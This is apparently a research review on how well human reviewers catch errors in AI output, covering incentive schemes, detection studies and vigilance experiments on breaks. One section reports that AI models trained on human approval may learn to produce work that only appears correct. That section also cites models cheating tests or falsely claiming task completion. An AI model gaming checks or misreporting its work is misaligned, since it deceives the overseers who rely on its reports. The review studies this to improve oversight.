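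Pay also does not have to rise in proportion to the number of correct outputs. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows without limit under any scheme based only on accuracy, but the minimum they derive for the general case grows far more slowly. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, that minimum rises with the logarithm of 1/p, so it would triple as the error rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, while pay in the table rises about a hundredfold. The best scheme could cost any amount above that minimum. Random spot checks do not avoid the problem, because nearly all the outputs they cover are correct too.

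Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors in a known share of outputs and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The chance of earning a bonus then depends on how many errors the organisation plants, not on the AI's own error rate. In the example above, planting errors in 10% of outputs and paying $80 for each correction would secure the same effort for an average of $6.40 per output, plus the cost of creating the errors. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, but they assumed that reviewers respond as the equations predict, so the results do not show how real people would behave.

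The model also leaves out false alarms, because its reviewers never spoil a correct output. In a job where people only accept or flag, someone who earns $80 for each planted error they flag and loses nothing for a false alarm would earn the most by flagging everything. To prevent this, the organisation would have to deduct pay for false alarms, and the size of the deduction would affect how sure reviewers need to be before they flag an output.

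Reviewers in the model know the AI's error rate and care only about pay and effort. Real reviewers may misjudge the error rate, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such mistakes affect their effort and whether a better AI then improves the final result. Many people also take pride in their work or want to avoid embarrassment, so they may check carefully for much less money than the model predicts. Incentives can also take forms other than bonuses. For example, airport screeners who miss too many planted threats face extra training, which gives them a reason to keep looking no matter how rarely passengers carry weapons.

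### When less checking is reasonable

Checking every output equally wastes time if people can tell which ones are likely to be wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident in its prediction. This is sensible if the AI is right more often when it is confident. In the 2025 version of the paper, the best policy left the confident cases to the AI alone and sent the others to people, who also saw the AI's prediction.

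However, people in the experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. A reviewer can therefore put in less effort because an AI seems confident and still be too sure of their own conclusion.

A good track record justifies less checking only if somebody checked the outputs. If a reviewer has read 100 outputs carefully and found no errors, the AI could still be wrong 3% of the time, since a system with that error rate would produce a clean record about once in 20 attempts. If careful reading catches only half of all errors, the error rate could be 6%. Outputs that the reviewer approved unread provide no evidence, even though they may add to the impression that the system never fails.

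The record also has to come from similar work. A coding agent may have corrected hundreds of spelling mistakes on a website without an error, but this is weak evidence that it can safely change how the site stores passwords. An update to the underlying AI model can also make an old record less relevant, and reviewers may not know about the update.

Even with an accurate idea of the error rate, reviewers and their employers may disagree about how much checking is worthwhile, since a missed error often has little consequence for the reviewer. In Bastani and Cachon's model, limited checking is a reasonable response to pay that gives the reviewer no reason to do more. The organisation makes a mistake if it treats the AI's outputs as checked and drops other safeguards.

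An organisation can avoid this by deciding openly which outputs need no review and having a second person read a random sample of them in full. The sample has to be large to detect rare errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 outputs would contain one error on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

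## How many errors reviewers of AI output catch

In recent experiments with AI output, reviewers caught about 40% to 90% of the errors, depending mainly on what they were checking. Few researchers have counted such errors, and those who did used outputs with far more errors than a good system would produce. The most detailed count comes from a study of people who wrote code with an AI agent.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

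Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each produce six short Python functions with a coding agent. Most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. The agent edited the file directly, and participants could then read and change the code, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. Each function had to pass hidden automatic checks before they could submit it. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

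Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a silent defect, meaning they broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. The other two failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. The order varied between participants. They saw their results after the first three tasks.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). They noticed another four but failed to fix them, so they detected 32 in total (45%). The rate varied widely between tasks.

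| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence, out of 5 | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a timetable | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Find each machine's current status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
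| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a person's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Merge labels that differ only in capital letters | Separated them again while sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| Add up charges and refunds | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 | 6.1 |

The overall rate could easily have been 20% or 60% with a different set of six defects. It measures how well these people found these defects, so it isn't a general hit rate for code review.

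Most participants who missed a defect had done some review. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks. But in 23 cases they only did something generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five cases they had this evidence but did not realise what it meant.

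In the billing task, finding the defect depended on the choice of test. A reviewer who tested a cancelled charge would have seen a correct total, because the code handled cancellations properly. Reviewers had to enter a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance was not zero. Requiring every reviewer to run at least one test of their own would have changed little here, since nearly all of them already ran more than one.

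Participants resolved more silent defects in the second round of the session (18 of 35, or 51%) than in the first (10 of 36, or 28%). They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants had also just seen their first-round results, and one said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Reviewers at work seldom find out what they missed, so their detection rate is probably closer to the first-round figure. Even that figure may be too high, because participants wore gaze-recording glasses and knew that researchers were studying them. On the other hand, one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

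Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was unrelated to success.

### The effect of a visible failure

A failed check might make reviewers more alert to errors in the next output. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

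The second group had only 11 tasks from six people, and one more success would have doubled its rate. If we treat the tasks as independent, 1 success in 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 41%. The published counts seem to be off by one. The two groups add up to 13 resolved defects, but the rate reported for all silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round (40% of 35) implies 14. That overall rate was almost the same as the 39% for silent defects that came before the visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

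If the pattern is real, reviewers may be more cautious for only one output after a failure. That would help little when errors are rare, because nearly all outputs would come long after the last failure.

### Assertions, image descriptions and web tasks

Some researchers have proposed that programmers check short assertions about code instead of the code itself. An assertion is a line that tests a condition, such as whether a list is sorted, and raises an error if the condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers can judge whether assertions are correct. They showed 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, ten Python functions each. Every function came with an assertion by one of two OpenAI models from 2023, and half of the assertions were wrong.

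The programmers recognised 49.0% of the wrong assertions and accepted 73.9% of the correct ones, so their false alarm rate was 26.1%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion c of about 0.3, so the programmers could barely tell wrong assertions from correct ones and were somewhat reluctant to call an assertion wrong.

Here too, results depended on the item. One function returns the distinct values that two lists have in common. The wrong assertion compared its result with a list that could contain duplicates, so it would reject a correct answer whenever a shared value appeared twice in the first list. Of the programmers who saw this assertion, 10% recognised the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. For another function, 82% recognised the wrong assertion but 18% accepted the correct one. Years of experience did not predict accuracy, whereas Python skill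 did in the coding agent study.

Plain-English explanations did not help. People were 54% accurate when an AI-written comment left out part of what the assertion tested, and 63% accurate with no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but people did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with exact ones.

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, used much easier material. They showed 27 people a picture for six seconds, then an AI-written sentence about it, one word at a time, and asked whether the sentence matched the picture. Each person judged 120 sentences, half of which contained a false detail, and overall accuracy was 84%. Participants recognised 86% of errors about attributes, such as the number of objects, 89% of errors about which objects were present, and 91% of errors about how objects were related. If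 these three figures are hit rates, the overall accuracy implies a false alarm rate of about 20% and a d′ of about 2.

These errors were easier to find because participants only had to compare a short sentence with a picture they had just seen. Zhu and colleagues also included only clear errors, leaving out the doubtful cases that a working reviewer would have to judge.

Participants wore a cap that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Within roughly the first fifth of a second, false words that they recognised as false produced stronger responses than correct words, but false words that they missed did not. Many of the missed errors may therefore never have seemed odd, in which case telling people to flag anything doubtful would not have helped. The recordings of missed errors are noisy, though, because each person missed only about seven false sentences on average.

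In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that carried out tasks in a web browser. They ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they wanted. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of 12 to compare aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the participant had believed a log that listed three added items, although only two were in the cart. These figures count only errors that remained in the final results, not those that participants caught along the way, so they cannot be used to calculate a hit rate.

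| Material | Items with errors | Errors detected | False alarm rate | Length of session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions from a coding agent (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 67%, half of them silent | 45% of silent defects (39% resolved) | Not reported | Six tasks, about 8 minutes for each with a silent defect |
| Assertions about Python functions (Kaufman and colleagues) | 50% | 49% | 26% | 45–60 minutes |
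| Sentences about pictures (Zhu and colleagues) | 50% | 86–91%, depending on the type of error | About 20%, inferred from overall accuracy | About 90 minutes, including 30 of preparation |
| Web tasks done by an agent (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Unknown | Unknown (16 of 31 final results were wrong) | Not reported | 60 minutes |

Figures from medicine suggest that review can remove most errors from some kinds of text. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were so common in these notes that anyone checking them would expect to find some.

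### Confidence, time and thoroughness

Reviewers' confidence ratings are a poor way to choose which approvals to send to a second reviewer. In the coding study, participants gave valid confidence ratings for 43 silent defects that they failed to resolve, and 34 of those ratings (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5. A second reviewer who checked only the cases rated 3 or lower would have seen nine of the 43. In the first round, average confidence was 4.3 for resolved defects and 4.1 for unresolved ones. Confidence was about the same in the second round, after participants had seen their results.

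Confidence was equally uninformative in the assertion experiment. Programmers' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 5, was between 3.98 and 4.14 whether the assertion was correct or wrong and whether they judged it correctly or not. Incomplete comments raised confidence from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25 but did not improve accuracy.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, but not much more accurately. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who used the old display. In earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

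Time spent distinguishes caught errors from missed ones better than confidence does, but it is hard to interpret. Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code after they found the defect. The difference was much smaller in the assertion experiment, where participants had nothing to fix. They spent 123 seconds on wrong assertions they recognised and 97 seconds on those they accepted. Participants in the coding study also resolved the most defects in the billing task, which took the least time on average. A minimum reading time would catch people who approve outputs without reading them, but it would not help someone who spends eight minutes testing the wrong thing.

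Self-ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful. Sixteen participants in the coding study resolved only one of the two silent defects, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, out of 5, for the one they resolved. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since some people always rate themselves highly. Participants gave these ratings at the end of each task, so finding a defect may have made them feel they had been thorough.

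Automatic monitoring of activity could be misleading. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing in tasks where they resolved the silent defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they did not. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, which keystroke-tracking software would record as idleness. Eye movements, heart measurements and breathing measurements did not reliably distinguish the resolved tasks from the others.

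### Rare errors and long sessions

None of these four experiments varied the share of items with errors or tested a share as low as 1%. In the coding study, two of every three functions initially had a defect, as did half of those that passed the checks straight away. Errors were just as common in the experiments with assertions and pictures, and in the teacher grading experiment every grade was wrong. The published hit rates therefore come from people who encountered errors frequently.

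Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of errors if errors were rare. When Fleck and Mitroff reduced prevalence from 50% to 2%, people searching for tools became stricter, raising their criterion c by about 0.8. If programmers judging assertions became stricter by the same amount and d′ stayed at 0.6, their hit rate would fall from 49% to about 20% and their false alarm rate from 26% to about 7%. In 1,000 assertions with ten errors, they would catch two errors and wrongly flag about 74 correct assertions. This is only an illustration, because careful reading may be less sensitive to prevalence than a search that takes a few seconds.

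A direct experiment would take many hours of reviewing. The programmers took roughly 100 seconds per assertion, so one person would need about 28 hours to judge 1,000 assertions containing ten errors. Researchers could instead give 500 people 20 assertions each, with 100 errors in total. Each person would need only about half an hour, but most would see no errors, and 20 assertions are too few to learn from experience that errors are rare. The researchers would have to tell participants this, or first train them on a longer series of correct assertions.

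Two other projects studied closely related questions. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) showed people one, three or five AI errors, but measured how much they then wanted to use the AI, not whether they could detect its errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment on people who label items to train AI systems. The researchers kept the share of targets constant among the ordinary items and varied it in a separate set that came with feedback. This tests whether feedback can change how people respond to rare targets, but the labellers were judging raw data, such as images of blood cells, not AI output.

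The labelling project also raises a problem for teams that rely on a majority vote. When everyone sees the same low share of targets, they may all become reluctant to report one. They then tend to miss the same items, so combining their answers removes fewer errors than it would if they made mistakes independently.

The effect of time on task is also largely unexplored. Detection rose from the first round to the second in the coding study, but practice and feedback could easily have hidden a loss of attention, and six varied tasks are a poor test of monotony. Kaufman and colleagues limited their experiment to ten assertions because people in a pilot study had begun to lose attention after that many. This is weak evidence that attention to AI-written code can decline within an hour, because the pilot was small and the main experiment avoided the decline instead of measuring it. Zhu and colleagues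 used the longest series, 120 sentences, but designed it to compare brain responses to true and false words, not performance early and late in the session.

### Errors that remain because reviewers miss them

In these experiments, researchers chose the errors. At work, reviewers see the errors that remain after training, which may have removed the ones they would have found most easily. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems behave as intended. If developers train an agent on human approval, it loses reward for errors that people notice but not for errors they miss, and a missed error may even increase its reward if it makes the result look better. The remaining errors are then mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

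A simple example shows how this would change the hit rate. Suppose an untrained system makes 50 easy errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 hard errors, of which they catch 10%. Training then removes nine-tenths of the easy errors. In the last row, it also doubles the number of hard errors, because it has rewarded work that only looks right.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Caught | Missed | Hit rate |
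|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After training removes easy errors | 5 | 50 | 9.5 | 45.5 | 17% |
| After training also doubles hard errors | 5 | 100 | 14.5 | 90.5 | 14% |

The hit rate falls by about two-thirds from the first row to the second, even though slightly fewer errors get past the reviewers. A low hit rate therefore does not prove that training has made a system more dangerous. In the last row, twice as many errors get through as in the second, but the hit rate is nearly the same. Planting only easy errors would not reveal this difference either, since reviewers would still catch 90% of them.

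Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons an AI's errors may be hard to spot. An AI can make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent writing a test for scheming in another AI might name the file "scheming_test.py", and the other AI could infer from the name that it is being tested. Copies of the same system tend to share weaknesses, so a reviewer who overlooks a mistake once may overlook it in hundreds of outputs. And agents can produce so much work that people feel pressure to review it quickly.

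The argument is strongest for work with no clear right answer, such as deciding what an experiment implies. In programming, developers can also train a system on automatic tests, which penalise some errors that no human reviewer would notice. But the remaining errors are the ones the tests miss, like the silent defects in the coding study, which the researchers designed to pass the checks.

There is some evidence that AI systems produce work that only appears successful. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Because these tasks had no honest solution, the figures are weak evidence of how often models cheat or make false claims in ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors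 are relatively easy to catch, and they are mainly concerned about future systems that do work people cannot easily verify.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop between reviewer fatigue and training. A tired reviewer who has stopped paying attention approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer later treats that approval as a sign of good work. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which give the next reviewer less reason to look closely. The paper argues that this could happen but has no experiment showing that it does. It suggests tracking whether an agent's outputs become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show more signs of fatigue.

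## Whether switching tasks for a few seconds prevents the decline

Switching tasks for a few seconds takes almost no time away from a reviewer's work. According to the goal-habituation account, a goal fades when it stays active without interruption, so a switch this short should be enough to keep the reviewer alert. In a 2011 experiment, brief switches did prevent the decline. Two later experiments, one of them about six times as large as the 2011 one, found no benefit, so a manager should not count on very brief switches to keep detection from falling.

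Researchers had known for decades that longer interruptions could help. Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or eliminated the decline in Mackworth's experiments. In another early experiment, people responded to flashes of light while also watching a clock hand for double jumps. People who worked without interruptions detected fewer jumps and responded more slowly to the flashes as the session went on. Both changes were much smaller in a group that stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes. In a third experiment, an interruption after 40 minutes made observers faster again, and a longer interruption helped more, which is consistent with recovery from fatigue. The interruptions in the 2011 experiment, by contrast, seemed too short for anyone to recover.

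### The experiment with remembered digits

Alejandro Lleras, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, had studied Troxler fading, in which a stationary object at the edge of a person's vision disappears from view while they keep looking at something else. He reasoned that a thought might fade in the same way if a person attended to it continuously, according to the university's press release *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find*. In a vigil, that thought is the goal of finding targets.

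Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, tested whether switching tasks for a few seconds prevents the decline in a study of 84 people. According to the magazine The American Scholar, vertical lines appeared on a screen about twice a second, and people pressed a key whenever a line was shorter than the others, as about 10% were. At that pace, a 40-minute session contains roughly 4,800 lines, 480 of them short, so people had to respond about 12 times a minute.

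Some of the participants first memorised four digits. The table shows how the four groups differed.

| Group | Memorised digits | Saw digits during the task | What they did with the digits | Performance over the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | Nothing | Declined |
| No-switch | Yes | No | Remembered them for a test at the end | Declined |
| Digit-ignored | No | Yes | Ignored them | Declined |
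| Switch | Yes | Yes | Responded to them during the task and took the test at the end | Did not decline |

Only the switch group had to stop looking for short lines to respond to digits, which took two or three seconds each time. The published descriptions disagree about the rest of the schedule. The University of Illinois describes a 50-minute task with digits at two points, while The American Scholar describes a 40-minute task with digits at three. In either case, the switches took less than ten seconds in total. The switch group was as good at telling short lines from long ones at the end as near the beginning.

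### What the comparison groups rule out

The control group shows that the task normally causes a decline. Without a control group, the switch group's steady performance could have meant that the task was too easy or too short to cause one.

The no-switch group showed the decline even though they had memorised digits and been told to respond if one of them appeared. Memorising digits and having a second thing to watch for throughout the session were therefore not enough to keep them alert.

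The digit-ignored group saw the same digits as the switch group, and its performance still declined. This suggests that a change on the screen is not enough to prevent the decline, even though a digit among thousands of lines is novel and might regain a drifting observer's attention. Comparing the two groups also provides the experiment's only evidence on whether a switch has to change the goal or the material. The material changed briefly for both groups, but the goal changed only for the group that had to respond to the digits. The comparison is a weak test of changing the material, though, because people told to ignore a digit hardly need to look at it.

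Ariga and Lleras concluded that the decline happens because the goal of the task fades, not because attentional resources run out. They argued that less than ten seconds away from the lines is too little time to restore resources used up over 40 minutes of work. They also argued that depletion should have made the switch group's decline at least as steep as the control group's, since the switch group had the added work of remembering the digits and responding to them.

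The argument against depletion is stronger than the one for goal habituation. Unlike the digit-ignored group, the switch group searched their memory, made a decision and pressed a key for a different reason, and any of these could have made them more alert for a while. The mindlessness account, in which people start to respond by routine because the task is monotonous, would also predict a benefit from having to stop and think. To isolate the change of goal, the researchers would have needed another group that kept searching for short lines while doing something equally demanding, such as judging how much shorter an occasional line was.

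If the goal fades and a switch restores it, detection should fall before each digit and jump back up afterwards. An average over ten minutes could hide this pattern. Comparing detection in the minute before each digit with the minute after it would be a more direct test than comparing the start of the session with the end.

In the press release, Lleras recommends taking brief breaks when studying for an exam or doing taxes. This goes well beyond the experiment, in which nobody took an ordinary break. According to The American Scholar, switches must not come so often that they become part of the main task, people must be able to return to the main task easily, and no switch will help someone who is truly tired. The first condition makes the account hard to refute unless its supporters specify in advance how often is too often, because they could otherwise explain a failed switch by saying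 that observers had merged the two goals into one.

### A larger test with 498 people

Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested goal habituation and mindlessness together. They gave 498 people a visual vigilance task. Some had to switch briefly to another task during the vigil, as in the earlier experiment. Others received content-free cues, signals that carry no information about the targets, and the rest were in comparison groups. If people miss targets because they have slipped into a routine, a content-free cue should bring them out of it.

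Sensitivity fell and responses slowed by an equivalent amount in every group. The groups also did not differ in how demanding they found the work or how often they reported thinking about something else. These ratings could have shown a benefit of switching that the detection scores were too noisy to reveal. If switching had brought people's attention back to the task, we would expect them to report fewer unrelated thoughts.

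An ordinary significance test cannot show that a treatment has no effect, because a nonsignificant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect one. Helton and Russell therefore used a Bayesian analysis to calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses. A factor of 3 in favour of no effect means the data are three times as likely if the treatment does nothing as if it has the kind of effect the researchers specified. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then be 75% sure that there is no effect. A factor of 10 would raise this to 91%.

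Helton and Russell describe their evidence for no effect as substantial, a label researchers usually give to Bayes factors between 3 and 10. This is moderately strong support, but it depends on the effect size assumed in the alternative hypothesis. If a treatment has a very small benefit, the data can still favour "no effect" over "a large effect", because a very small benefit is closer to none. The result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a brief switch prevents the decline altogether, but weaker evidence against the possibility that it helps a little.

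If Ariga and Lleras divided their 84 people equally among four groups, each group had 21. With groups that small, the true difference between two groups has to be about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The standard deviation here measures how much people within a group differ from one another in their change over the session. If switching tasks has a moderate benefit of 0.4 standard deviations, the experiment would detect it only about one time in four. The observed difference would have to be at least 0.62 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, so a significant published result would exaggerate the benefit by more than half.

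The same comparison is much more precise with 498 people. Even if Helton and Russell had split them into six groups of 83, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations between two of the groups, and would almost certainly have detected a difference of 0.9.

### Rest breaks and goal switches late in the session

The same laboratory, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, then compared brief switches with rest. Ross, Russell and Helton (2014), in *Effects of breaks and goal switches on the vigilance decrement*, had people judge the length of lines, as Ariga and Lleras had done. In a first study without interruptions, sensitivity fell at a roughly constant rate over the session. People rated the task about as stressful and demanding as other moderately demanding vigilance tasks.

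In the second study, Ross and colleagues added rest breaks and goal switches late in the session, testing each with and without the other. This design can separate the effect of a pause from the effect of a new goal, which is difficult when every switch also gives people a moment away from the task.

Switching goals did not reduce the decline in sensitivity or make it depart significantly from a straight line. With rest breaks, sensitivity recovered after the first rest but not after the second, so the decline reversed and then resumed, a pattern statisticians call a cubic trend. Rest also lowered people's ratings of effort and time pressure.

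Ross and colleagues argue that these results fit the depletion account. The first rest and the failed goal switches do, but the second rest is harder to explain, since depleted resources should recover then too. They might recover more slowly late in a session, which would make the second rest too short, but that assumption would need its own test.

In *Rest is best*, a later paper from the same laboratory, Helton and Russell (2015) point out that people who don't know when a break will end may spend it watching for the task to resume, which itself requires sustained attention. This could explain why rest has had no benefit in some other experiments. It doesn't obviously explain why the first rest helped and the second did not, unless people knew more about when the first would end.

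The first rest's effect on sensitivity differs from what Donald Broadbent had expected. Klein and Feltmate quote him as saying in 1961 that he strongly suspected performance recovers after a rest because observers change their criterion, not because their sensitivity returns. The 2014 result suggests that sensitivity can recover too, although a change of criterion can look like a change of sensitivity when false alarm rates are very low. The same problem could affect the 2011 experiment. If false alarms were very rare and responding to digits kept people willing to report short lines, the extra hits would have kept that group's calculated sensitivity above that of the other groups, even if all the groups could tell the lines apart equally well.

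### Why the results might differ

The table compares the three experiments. The two with negative results did not exactly repeat the first one's procedure, which could explain why they did not find the same effect.

| | Ariga and Lleras | Helton and Russell (2012) | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find short lines, 10% of all lines | Visual vigilance task | Judge the length of lines |
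| Interruptions | Responses to memorised digits | Brief task switches or content-free cues | Goal switches, rest breaks or both |
| Timing | Two or three points in a session of 40–50 minutes | During the vigil | Late in the session |
| Effect of brief switches | No decline | Same decline as without them | Same decline as without them |

Chance is the simplest explanation. A small experiment can produce a large difference between groups even if the treatment has little or no effect, especially when researchers are more likely to publish positive results. The 2012 experiment deserves more weight because its sample was much larger.

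The timing of the switches could reconcile the first experiment with the third. Ariga and Lleras interrupted people throughout the session and claimed that this stopped the goal from fading, whereas Ross and colleagues waited until late in the session. Perhaps a switch can keep a goal active but cannot revive one that has already faded. But the idea that goals fade came from Troxler fading, in which an object that has completely disappeared comes back when the person moves their eyes. By analogy, setting a faded goal aside and returning to it should bring it back. Late timing also can't explain the 2012 result if the switches in that experiment came before most of the decline.

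The frequency of switches could matter too, because observers may treat very frequent switches as part of a single, more complicated task, and the goal may fade between very rare ones. But supporters of goal habituation haven't specified a range of frequencies that should work, so using frequency to dismiss a negative result would make their account untestable. An experiment that varied only the interval between switches, for example from one to 15 minutes, would show whether such a range exists.

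Differences in task difficulty might also explain why the 2011 and 2014 results differ. A harder task might tire people quickly, while an easier one might mainly bore them, and a few seconds of something else might relieve boredom but not tiredness. The 2011 result would then hold only for easy work, and brief switches would be less useful for reviewing AI output, since reasoning about code or comparing a report with a scan is not easy. However, people who judged line lengths in the 2014 study found the task only moderately demanding, so extreme difficulty is unlikely to explain why switching didn't help them.

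The target rate probably cannot explain the conflicting results. In the 2011 experiment, a target appeared about every five seconds, and each one presumably reminded people what they were looking for. Rarer targets would provide fewer reminders, so if goal habituation causes the decline, the decline should be steeper and switching should help more. A lower target rate would therefore make it harder to explain why switching didn't help. A higher rate might make this easier to explain, but the frequent targets should then have slowed the decline even without switching.

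In the later experiments, brief switches did not prevent the decline, although people's performance left room for them to help. Sensitivity declined clearly in every group in 2012 and steadily in the uninterrupted 2014 study.

Both negative results come from the same laboratory, which has long defended the depletion account, so they are less independent than they appear. Ariga and Lleras likewise proposed the account that their experiment supported. A replication by researchers with no stake in either theory, who registered their analysis in advance, would be more informative than another experiment by either side. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, it would need about 175 people in each of two groups, or 350 in total. Repeating all four original groups at that size would take about 700 people.

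No later study appears to have repeated the 2011 experiment directly. *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* (Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues, 2017) and *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, 2025) tested related ideas, but with a single interruption in the middle of the task. In the 2025 experiment, the interruption lasted about three minutes. A benefit from such an interruption would not show that a few seconds are enough.

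On current evidence, switching tasks for a few seconds most likely has little or no effect on the decline. A small benefit could still be worthwhile if switching had no downside, but it would be hard to notice at work. Suppose that lapses lower a reviewer's hit rate from 84% to 76% by the end of a session, and that brief switches prevent the entire drop. If the reviewer read 1,000 outputs and ten contained errors, the switches would help catch less than one more error on average, even if the hit rate would otherwise have been 76% throughout. A team would need many planted errors and many reviewers to distinguish this benefit from chance.

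Reviewers of AI output may also gain less from brief task switches than people watching lines do. A developer who reads an agent's code also runs tests, looks up functions and writes instructions to the agent, and each of these briefly replaces the goal of finding errors. If a few seconds on another goal is enough to prevent the decline, the developer should already be largely protected from it. Approving hundreds of similar permission prompts in a row is closer to the 2011 experiment, so that job would be the best place to test whether an occasional unrelated question helps.

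## Longer switches to tasks that differ in goal or material

Switching to another task for a few seconds probably does little to help a reviewer who has begun to miss errors. A switch lasting minutes allows more time for recovery and can involve very different work. The new task may change the goal (what the reviewer is looking for or deciding), the material, or both. The table shows the options for someone who has been checking AI-written code, and it places the tasks that researchers have used as interruptions where they fit best. It omits rest because a resting reviewer isn't looking for or deciding anything.

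| | Same material | New material |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | Keep checking code for errors. In experiments: the groups that continued without interruption | Check code for errors, then prose for errors. In experiments: letter detection (2015) |
| New question | Check code for security flaws, then similar code for correctness. In experiments: spatial memory (2015 and 2017), a demanding visual and spatial task (2017) | Check code for security flaws, then decide which of two summaries reads better. In experiments: verbal memory (2015 and 2017), naming colours (2025) |

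Letter detection fits least well. People who switch from watching for a distant dot to watching for the letter O are still looking for a rare target, but the target is different, so strictly speaking their goal has changed too. AI review has the same complication, because errors in code look very different from errors in prose, even if reviewers are told to find errors in both.

### Rest and three other tasks in a seven-minute vigil

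Helton and Russell made the most direct comparison in *Rest is best* (2015). An oval flashed to the left or right of a central cross every 1.2 seconds. Students pressed the space bar if the oval was 25 millimetres from the cross and did nothing if it was 20 millimetres away. Eight of every 44 ovals (18%) were targets. The task is hard enough that detection declines within five minutes.

In the larger of two experiments, 521 students watched ovals for two blocks of 1.76 minutes each. An interruption of the same length followed, and then a final block of ovals. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of five groups:

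- The rest group did nothing, and a message every 20 seconds or so gave the time remaining.
- The verbal memory group saw four capital letters and then judged whether a lower-case letter matched one of them.
- The spatial memory group saw three dots and then judged whether a circle marked the position of one of them.
- The letter detection group watched for an O among Ds and backwards Ds.
- The last group went on watching ovals.

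The table compares the final block with the block just before the interruption. A′ measures sensitivity on a scale from 0.5 to 1, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| During the interruption | Students | Change in A′ | Change in response time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 130 | +0.053 (0.034 to 0.072) | −12 (−22 to −2) |
| Verbal memory | 96 | +0.024 (−0.001 to 0.049) | +4 (−14 to 21) |
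| Letter detection | 95 | +0.004 (−0.019 to 0.027) | +25 (11 to 39) |
| Spatial memory | 91 | −0.011 (−0.035 to 0.013) | +18 (6 to 31) |
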